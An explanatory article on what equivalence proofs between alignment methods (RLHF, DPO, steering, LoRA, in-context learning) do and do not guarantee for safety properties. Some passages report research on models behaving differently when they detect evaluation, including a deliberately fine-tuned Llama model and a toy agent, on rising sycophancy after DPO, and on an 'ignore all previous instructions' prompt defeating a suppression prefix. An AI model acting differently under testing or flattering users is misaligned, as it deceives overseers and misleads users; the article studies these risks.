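# What equivalence proofs between alignment methods do and do not transfer

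## Which methods are said to be equivalent, and in what sense?

Developers can change how a large language model behaves after its basic training in several ways. They can train it further on good examples or human judgements (fine-tuning), add a vector to its internal state while it runs (activation steering), or put worked examples in the prompt without changing the model. Over the last few years, researchers have proved that some of these methods are equivalent to others. The best-known proof links two ways of training on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Others link activation steering to fine-tuning, and learning from a prompt to gradient descent.

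These proofs use "equivalent" in different senses. Some show that two methods would reach the same best model if training were perfect. Another shows only that two methods give the same output on a single input. To tell whether a safety property of one method also holds for the other, a reader first needs to know exactly what the proof makes equal.

### What a language model is

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. For each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. A program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Researchers write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x, and they call a model a *policy* when they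 treat it as a distribution over responses to each prompt.

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model computes the activations from the weights and the prompt, so they vary with the prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes a vector of activations for every token. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

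Training changes a model's weights, nearly always by gradient descent. The developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts y as w times x, and its loss is half the squared error. If w is 1 and the only training example is x = 2, y = 6, the model predicts 2, so the error is −4 and the loss is 8. The gradient is the error times x, which is −8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Training a language model repeats this kind of step very many times, updating all the weights at once.

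### Six methods

Fine-tuning means changing a trained model's weights by further training. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write or collect good responses to a set of prompts and gradient descent raises the probability of those responses. The loss for each response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. SFT usually comes before preference training. The model it produces then serves as the *reference policy*, written π_ref, and later training should not move the model too far from it.

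RLHF uses comparisons in place of model answers, partly because people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. After SFT, the model produces pairs of responses and human labellers pick the better of each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r(x, y), by assuming that the labellers' choices follow the *Bradley-Terry model*:

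P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the chance that the first is preferred is one half. If the first has a reward higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if higher by 3, about 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

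The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The *KL divergence* in the second term measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the new policy, measured in nats. Suppose that only two responses exist and the reference policy gives each of them 50%. A trained policy that gives them 90% and 10% is then about 0.37 nats away, and an unchanged policy is at zero. The objective falls by β for each nat. To increase the objective, developers have the model generate responses, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optization (PPO). Generating and scoring responses inside the training loop takes a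 lot of compute.

DPO keeps the comparisons and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues define an *implicit reward*, β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), and put it where the Bradley-Terry model has the reward. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is

−ln σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l)

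At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the implied probability of the human's choice rises from 50% to 80% and the loss drops to 0.22. OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization* gives a typical pair of responses to a user who asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred response describes the morning cloud and gives the high and the low, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold.

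Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. It draws n responses from the model, scores them with a reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the chance that this response is in the top tenth of the model's responses by reward is about 81%, since all sixteen draws miss that tenth only 19% of the time. Each answer takes sixteen responses' worth of computing. Best-of-n still defines a new distribution over responses, which is why it can be compared with RLHF.

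Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged. At some layer, the developer replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α sets its strength. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method that runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference in activations as v. Newer methods learn the intervention by gradient descent. Either way, the developer can restore the original model by switching off the intervention, whereas ordinary fine-tuning is hard to undo.

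In-context learning doesn't require access to the model's internals. The user writes a prompt with a few examples, such as five English words with their French translations, followed by a sixth English word. A capable model continues the pattern by translating the sixth word. The model's weights don't change, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed from the prompt.

### Five senses of "equivalent"

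DPO and RLHF are said to share the same ideal optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the RLHF objective exactly and use the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so the policy can be fitted directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy that best fits the comparisons under DPO is then the one RLHF would reach with the same comparisons and perfect optimization. In practice, the two methods can take completely different paths during training and end at different policies.

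This also requires that the two methods can reach the *same set of functions*, which is a separate sense of equivalence. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be represented as some policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the optimum. Their theorem covers all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward models and the policies cover the same set of functions and if the set of policies contains the optimum, an assumption known as realizability. They devote much of the paper to why RLHF still tends to perform better in practice.

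Steering and fine-tuning do not pass this test in general. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study a simplified layer whose output is its input x plus weighted features of x. Fine-tuning the feature weights leaves the x term unchanged, while steering the output can only change both terms together. Each method can therefore produce functions that the other cannot.

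For this pair, Adila and colleagues prove the *same change to first order*: a small change to the weights and a suitable small change to the activations can move a layer's output by the same amount, up to an error that shrinks faster than the change does. A first-order estimate treats a curve as a straight line near the starting point. For e^s near zero, the line is 1 + s. At s = 0.1 it gives 1.1, where the true value is 1.105, and at s = 1 it gives 2, where the true value is 2.718. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of estimate to compute steering vectors from weight updates that fine-tuning has already produced. Their bound on the error grows with at least the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength at least quadruples the bound. The equivalence is exact only in the limit of no change, so it is approximate for the noticeable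 changes people want from steering or fine-tuning.

A third sense in which prompts and weight updates are said to be equivalent is that they give the *same output on one given input*. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a transformer layer reads some context followed by a query, one can delete the context, add a particular small matrix to the MLP's weights, and get the same output. The paper calls this functional equivalence, meaning that the output is identical to that of a different computation, which the hardware never performs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to layers closer to those in working models. The identity is exact and doesn't rely on the weight change being small. But the matrix depends on the query as well as the context, so a new query generally needs a new matrix,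 whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

The strictest sense is the *same sequence of updates*, in which two methods take matching steps throughout training. SPIN trains a model to favour human demonstrations over its own samples. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average gradient of one SPIN variant equals that of plain SFT, whatever the model class, so the two methods make the same update on average when they start from the same weights and use the same step size.

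A looser version of this claim started the comparison between prompts and training. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) constructs a simplified attention layer that carries out a gradient descent step on the examples in a prompt. The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax function that working transformers use, and *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) treats this difference as a limit on the interpretation. In another version of the claim, Dherin and colleagues write the effect of each successive token in a prompt as a gradient step, but they remark that one can write any sequence of weight changes this way by choosing a suitable loss. Calling the process gradient descent is therefore informative only if the loss is one that somebody would have wanted to minimise.

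### Robustness, failure modes and guarantees

People who care about safety mostly want to know whether three kinds of property carry over from one method to another, and none of the five senses of equivalence refers to any of them.

*Robustness* is the degree to which good behaviour holds up when the input or the conditions change. Ostermann and colleagues use a closely related criterion, which they call reliability, to compare methods. For example, a classifier built by in-context learning from eight labelled examples is robust to their order if it gives the same answers when someone shuffles them. Often it does not, and Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing and to the order of examples as a known weakness of prompting.

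A *failure mode* is a recognisable, recurring way of going wrong. Sycophantic agreement, which means going along with what a user says whether or not it is right, is a good example because researchers have traced it through the stages of a real pipeline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of such agreement in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, more than doubles after the DPO stage and stays elevated through the reinforcement learning that follows. The choice of data also affects the rate, so the loss function is not the only possible cause. The rate was higher after training only on pairs that set a strong model's response against a much weaker model's than after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

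A *safety guarantee* is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. For example, it might state that a trained policy always gives the response people prefer a higher probability than the one they reject. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither RLHF nor DPO ensures this when the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, and proposes a modified method meant to guarantee it. That guarantee's assumptions include the Bradley-Terry model and a limit on how far training may stop short of the best fit. Equivalence proofs also hold only under their own assumptions.

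### Why practitioners care

The method said to be equivalent usually needs less compute or trains fewer parameters than the one it is compared with. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open model, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two computing nodes (56 node-hours), while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one (4 node-hours). Average scores were similar, with PPO slightly behind, though the team had not tuned PPO and thought that more effort might have raised its score. Most of the saving comes from DPO not having to generate text during training. The drawback, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), is that DPO cannot directly explore behaviour outside its fixed set of comparisons. Using steering, Adila and colleagues trained 0.04% of the parameters and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average.

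DPO spread fast on this basis. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) show that it is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead trains against a reward model, so that the reward applies to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset.

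It is hard to say how much of this adoption rests on the proof. Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to its offer of theoretical equivalence with a simpler implementation. Meta's stated reasons in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) were that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Those are empirical findings that don't depend on the proof. The Instella team, however, found at first that DPO left their model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in a model of more conventional design. They could not have predicted this from the mathematics of DPO. Their model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and they fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load between the sub-networks.

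Product documentation tends to omit the conditions on the equivalence. When Microsoft brought DPO to its Azure service in December 2024, the announcement (Muralidharan, 2024) described the method as lighter and faster than RLHF "while being equally effective at alignment", and Microsoft's documentation page, *Direct preference optimization (preview)*, uses the same phrase. A Microsoft developer post (2026) lists "Safety & Harmfulness Reduction" among the best uses of DPO. The 2023 theorem is about the optimum of a training objective, whereas equal effectiveness at alignment would be a fact about finished models. A customer who picks DPO to make a model less harmful is relying on that fact, whether or not anyone has checked it for that model.

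## When does a property carry over from one method to its equivalent?

Suppose a company has good evidence that its RLHF-trained model gives dangerous advice in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. The company wants to switch to a cheaper method that somebody has proved equivalent, without gathering the evidence again. This is sound if the property depends only on what the proof makes equal, and if the proof's assumptions hold in the situations where the company needs the property.

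The rate of dangerous advice on a prompt depends only on the policy, since it is the sum of π(y | x) over all dangerous responses y. Two methods that produce exactly the same policy therefore have the same rate. They also have the same average reward and are equally vulnerable to any jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training). Flaws carry over too, so if labellers preferred flattering answers and the best policy under RLHF flatters users, the best policy under any method with the same optimum also flatters them.

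Other properties depend on more than the policy. How quickly a model learns a dangerous skill during further fine-tuning depends on its weights, and many different sets of weights give the same policy. Some equivalences, such as the single-query identity that Dherin and colleagues prove, cover less than a whole policy.

Most real cases narrowly miss the conditions because the two policies are only nearly equal, or equal only on most prompts. This does not guarantee that a safety property will nearly carry over when the harm is rare.

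### Nearly equal policies and rare events

Call the original policy P and its replacement Q, and let an event E be any set of responses, such as all those that contain dangerous advice. The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. That largest difference occurs for the set of all responses that Q makes more likely than P does. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so Q's surplus on this set equals its shortfall on the rest, and the distance is half the sum of |Q(y) − P(y)| over all responses. For every event, by definition,

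|Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Developers rarely know this distance for two language models, but they often know the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

The bound also holds when averaged over prompts, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. If the mean KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the average probability of an event can differ by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. That is a useful limit for an event that happens 40% of the time. But it is far too loose to preserve a guaranteed harm rate of 1 in 10,000, because the replacement's rate could be 7.1% without breaking the bound.

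Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, so it exaggerates the problem. A sharper method sorts all responses into harmful and harmless and compares only the two totals. Sorting can't increase the KL divergence, so if p and q are the harm rates of P and Q,

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

*Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper on finding groups in networks, uses this inequality to control rare events. With p at 1 in 10,000 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the largest possible q is about 0.38%. That is far below 7%, but still 38 times the guaranteed rate. No proof that starts from the KL divergence alone can give a tighter bound, because raising the total probability of the original policy's harmful responses from 0.01% to 0.38%, and shrinking all other probabilities in proportion, produces a policy about 0.01 nats from the original.

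A bound on the *ratio* of probabilities works much better. Suppose Q(y) ≤ c · P(y) for every response y. Summing over the set E of harmful responses gives Q(E) ≤ c · P(E). With c = 2, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 under P becomes at most 2 in 10,000 under Q, and 1 in a billion becomes at most 2 in a billion.

Research on copyright, where the rare event is a model reproducing a protected text, offers the clearest comparison of the two kinds of bound. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) gets a multiplicative bound from the KL divergence only by assuming that the log ratio seldom strays far from its average, and has to add a term for the times when it does. In the tests in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), a typical 64-token passage has a probability of e^(−204.8) under a model that never trained on the work. Suppose a second model may differ from that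 one by up to half the exponent, 102.4 nats. If this limit applies to the log ratio, the passage's probability stays below e^(−102.4), which is less than 1 in 10^44. If it applies to the KL divergence, the second model can print the passage about half the time.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method that keeps one model's output close to a safer model's, can enforce a ratio bound on each token, but it mainly uses the KL divergence on the grounds that a worst-case rule is too restrictive for copyright. Per-token bounds also multiply over a response. A factor of e^0.01 lets each token become only about 1% more likely, but over 500 tokens it grows to e^5, about 148, which could raise a response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5%. Best-of-n has a ratio bound built in, since it can't make any response more than n times as likely.

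### Typical prompts and prompts that an attacker chooses

An average over prompts can hide a very large difference on a few of them. Suppose two policies agree exactly on 999 prompts out of 1,000. On the last prompt, the first policy gives a harmful response 1 time in 10,000 and the second gives one every time. The KL divergence on that prompt is ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, so the mean over all the prompts is 0.0092, which is below the 0.01 that looked small. Someone who picks prompts at random hits the failure about once in a thousand tries, while an attacker who knows the prompt succeeds every time. The mean also sets no limit on the divergence for prompts left out of the average. (Preference training has the same problem, called coverage, with responses missing from its data.) Even a ratio bound that holds for each prompt offers no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts, as *Blameless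 Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out.

In a small example, *DUET* (2026) compares a model whose prompt starts with a prefix that suppresses its knowledge of Harry Potter with a copy trained to behave the same way without the prefix. On a measure of how much they still revealed across 500 questions, the model with the prefix scored 4.5 and the copy scored 6.0, against 40 for the untreated model. When an instruction to ignore all previous instructions was added, the model with the prefix scored 37.6 and the copy scored 7.3. The added instruction cancelled the prefix, which the copy did not have. The scores on ordinary questions were not enough to predict this difference.

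In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026), Santos-Grueiro argues that more testing alone cannot solve the problem. The theorem assumes that evaluators see behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a model can act on cues correlated with being tested, and that some pair of models agrees in every tested situation but differs elsewhere. Both models then produce every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no test of that kind can tell them apart. A perfect score therefore identifies only a class of indistinguishable models, some of which may be unsafe.

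A toy simulation shows that two agents can fail at nearly the same rate in testing but at very different rates in deployment. Each agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but are present only half the time in deployment. The first agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the second takes a risky short cut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes each, they failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of test runs, respectively, and in 0.024% and 48.4% of deployment runs.

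The theorem follows almost immediately from its third assumption, so it isn't evidence of how common such pairs are among real models. Santos-Grueiro built one with ordinary fine-tuning. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, learned to print a refusal label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a compliance label when told it was deployed. It did this on every held-out prompt, but the switch depended on the exact wording. With paraphrases of those statements, the model printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. This is evidence that people can make such a model on purpose, but only weak evidence that one would arise by accident.

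The same work also gives a reason to make tests realistic. It shows that the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the model's input carries about whether it is being tested or deployed. If tests look exactly like ordinary use, I is zero and the behaviour must match. If I is just 0.01 nats, the bound is already 14 percentage points. An attacker's prompts also may not look like ordinary use.

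### The same function with different weights

Two models can agree on every possible input and still react differently when somebody changes them. The smallest example is a network with two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the network returns x for every positive input and zero for the rest. With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, it does the same, because the weights still multiply to 1. No prompt, typical or hostile, can distinguish the two networks. But adding 0.01 to w₂ raises the first network's output by 1% and doubles the second's.

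Fine-tuning makes this kind of change. Suppose we fine-tune both networks on one example, x = 1 and y = 2, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.0001. Both start with an output of 1 and an error of −1. The gradient for w₂ is the error times w₁ · x, which is −1 in the first network and −100 in the second. After one step, the first network's output is 1.0002 and the second's is 2.00, which matches the target. The networks computed the same function before this step and now compute different ones, even though the data and training procedure were the same.

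Full-sized language models can also be changed internally without changing their outputs. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rotated the internal vectors of LLaMA-2 7B and adjusted the neighbouring weights to undo each rotation, so the outputs stayed the same at full precision. They then rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. Across 100 random rotations, the best version scored 13 points higher than the worst in average accuracy on reasoning tasks. A few very large values force the rounding levels further apart, which leaves little precision for the other values, and some rotations spread these large values out better than others.

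For safety, the most telling experiment is about *unlearning*, the attempt to remove a dangerous skill from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used Korean as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They got the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

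Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle, again to a divergence near zero, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The small mismatch that remained between the outputs therefore doesn't explain the bilingual model's result. The difference came from the starting weights, which in the bilingual model still held something that its outputs no longer showed. This matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, since other people can fine-tune them.

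### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many developers treat full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as interchangeable without any proof, because their scores match. Full fine-tuning updates every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds (α/r) · BA, where B and A are thin matrices, α is a scale, and the rank r is their smaller dimension. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million.

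In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether equal scores mean equal solutions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks and analysed existing LLaMA models trained on code, mathematics or instructions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on the rank. The scores were further apart on the common-sense task WinoGrande, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and LoRA between 62.1% and 65.5%.

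The two methods changed the weights differently, however. Any matrix has a set of directions, called singular vectors, that can be ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions nearly unchanged, but LoRA often added new ones near the top of the list that resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. They disappeared when LoRA's rank was very high, which makes it much like full fine-tuning.

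These directions contributed to forgetting, which the researchers measured as worse prediction of text like the model's original training data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates (the step size in gradient descent), the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In one model, this reduced forgetting by a third without lowering accuracy. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

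After a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, though it forgot more at high learning rates. After six tasks in a row, LoRA had forgotten more of the earlier ones, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. Two models with the same score on the first task could therefore respond differently to further training, much like the two rescaled networks. The parallel isn't exact, because two classifiers that are both right 87% of the time can be wrong about different sentences, so these models never computed the same function. The result shows the risk of relying on matching scores, which are a much weaker kind of equality than a proof provides.

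Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if developers apply it to all layers and tune its learning rate, which should be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, a rank of 1 was enough. But it compares the methods on loss, reward and test scores, not on forgetting. *VeFA* (2025) found intruder dimensions again in a larger RoBERTa model, and noted that a layer with only a moderate number of them can still carry much of the update, so counting them is a crude measure.

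*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains when intruders appear. An intruder forms in a layer once the strongest direction of the update exceeds a threshold, which can be estimated from the layer's original weights. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, whereas full fine-tuning spread a similar change over more than 300 and stayed at least 100 times below the threshold. With the same LoRA recipe at rank 256, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral cut the share to 27% and removed about three quarters of the forgetting, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the base model and on the learning rate, which developers often copy from earlier work.

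The learning rate also explains some of the reported gaps in accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to flag unsafe prompts, having decided in advance to count a difference within 2 percentage points as equivalence. With standard learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on their main comparison, which was too close to the margin to settle whether the methods were equivalent. After they tuned both methods the same way, LoRA led by 0.4 points and the two met the criterion for equivalence.

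That conclusion covers prompts like those in training, and there is less evidence for other prompts. One pair of classifiers, which also learned to write a reason after each verdict, scored almost the same on familiar prompts (82.7% for LoRA and 82.6% for full fine-tuning) and on a set with many adversarial prompts (69.0% and 68.7%). The LoRA classifier wrongly flagged 29% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the fully fine-tuned one flagged 34%, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

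The weakness is much clearer than any difference between the methods. Every classifier that Alderete and colleagues trained, with either method, flagged 27% to 66% of these harmless prompts. A general model about twenty times larger, given only a prompt for the task, flagged 2% to 3%, but it scored lower than nearly all the trained classifiers on familiar prompts.

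## What does the proof linking DPO to RLHF establish?

Rafailov and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same best possible policy. The proof uses little more than the rules for logarithms, and a reader can check every line with a small example.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1.

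### From the objective to the best policy

The reward and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The unchanged reference policy has an average reward of 0.3 and no penalty, so it scores 0.3. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.693, so it scores only 0.307. The best policy answers A more often than the reference policy does, but not always.

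To find it, Rafailov and colleagues write the reward as β ln e^(r(y)/β) and merge the two logarithms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominators were probabilities, but they don't add up to 1. In the example they are 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074, which add up to 1.733. Dividing each by this total, called Z, gives a proper distribution:

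π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only optimum, and its score is β ln Z, or 0.550 in the example.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
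|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.173, although people prefer B to C. Under this formula, a response gains probability only if its reward is above β ln Z, which is 0.550 here, and B's reward is 0. So a fall in a preferred response's probability does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

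This step relies on several assumptions. The reference policy must give every response some probability, because otherwise the log ratio is undefined. The policy being trained must also be able to assign any probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so the result applies to it only if it can represent π* (realizability). RLHF also reaches π* only if its optimization is exact.

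### From the best policy back to the reward

The formula for π* is older than DPO, but developers can't use it directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

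The first term is the implicit reward from the last column of the table. For response A, 0.450 + 0.550 gives back the reward of 1. Z is still unknown, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. In a comparison, the two copies of β ln Z cancel:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β ln(π*(B) / π_ref(B)))

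In the example, the difference is 0.450 − (−0.550) = 1, so people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, exactly as the original rewards imply. This is where the proof uses the assumption of Bradley-Terry preferences. (Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses.)

The DPO loss then comes from replacing the unknown π* with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice that labellers made.

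### Rewards that differ by a constant

Because Z cancels, comparisons carry no information about it, or about anything else that adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 11, 10 and 9 for three responses to the same prompt are equivalent to rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

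Two lemmas show why this doesn't invalidate the proof. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons, because the constant cancels out of every difference. They also have the same optimal policy. For example, adding 10 to every reward multiplies all three numbers in the table's fourth column by e^10, and Z grows by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The constant is the only thing comparisons can't reveal about the reward, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

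The theorem then shows that every class of equivalent rewards contains some policy's implicit reward. Subtracting β ln Z from each reward gives the implicit rewards, 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one policy's implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by a constant, all the probabilities of one policy would be the same multiple of the other's. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the multiple must be 1 and the constant zero. DPO can therefore fit any pattern of preferences that an unrestricted reward model can fit, and each pattern corresponds to exactly one policy.

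The missing constant can still matter for safety. Rewards of −9, −10 and −11 also belong to the class in the example, and they might describe a prompt for which all three responses are terrible. A model trained with RLHF or DPO can't learn from comparisons among the three that it should have given none of them. Labellers would also need to compare them with a better response, such as a refusal.

### Minimising the loss with unlimited comparisons

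It remains to show that training on the DPO loss leads to π*. Suppose labellers compare A and B again and again. They choose A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9% of the time, so the average loss on this pair is

−0.731 · ln σ(d) − 0.269 · ln σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss is 0.693 at d = 0, falls to 0.582 at d = 1, and is back up to 0.665 at d = 2. Its minimum is at d = 1, where the predicted probability matches the labellers' choices. In the same way, the best difference is 1 for B and C and 2 for A and C.

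One policy achieves all three. A difference of 1 between A and B means π(A) / π(B) = (0.5 / 0.3) · e, or 4.53, and a difference of 1 between B and C means π(B) / π(C) = (0.3 / 0.2) · e, or 4.08. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to 1 are 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, the same as the RLHF optimum.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves more generally that DPO picks the implicit reward, among those the network can represent, whose predicted choices are closest to those of the true reward. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, weighted by how often labellers compared that pair. If the network can represent the true reward, every divergence is zero at the optimum, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the reward DPO picks depends on which pairs were collected.

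Labellers don't need to compare every pair. The ratios of A to B and of B to C were enough to fix the policy, so comparing A with C was redundant. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the comparisons must connect all the responses, directly or through others. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the responses split into two unconnected groups, no amount of data within the groups can rank a response in one against a response in the other. Suppose labellers compare only A and B. The loss then fixes only the ratio of A to B, so a policy that gives C 90% of the probability can fit the data perfectly. A separate reward model has the same problem, because no comparison constrains C's reward.

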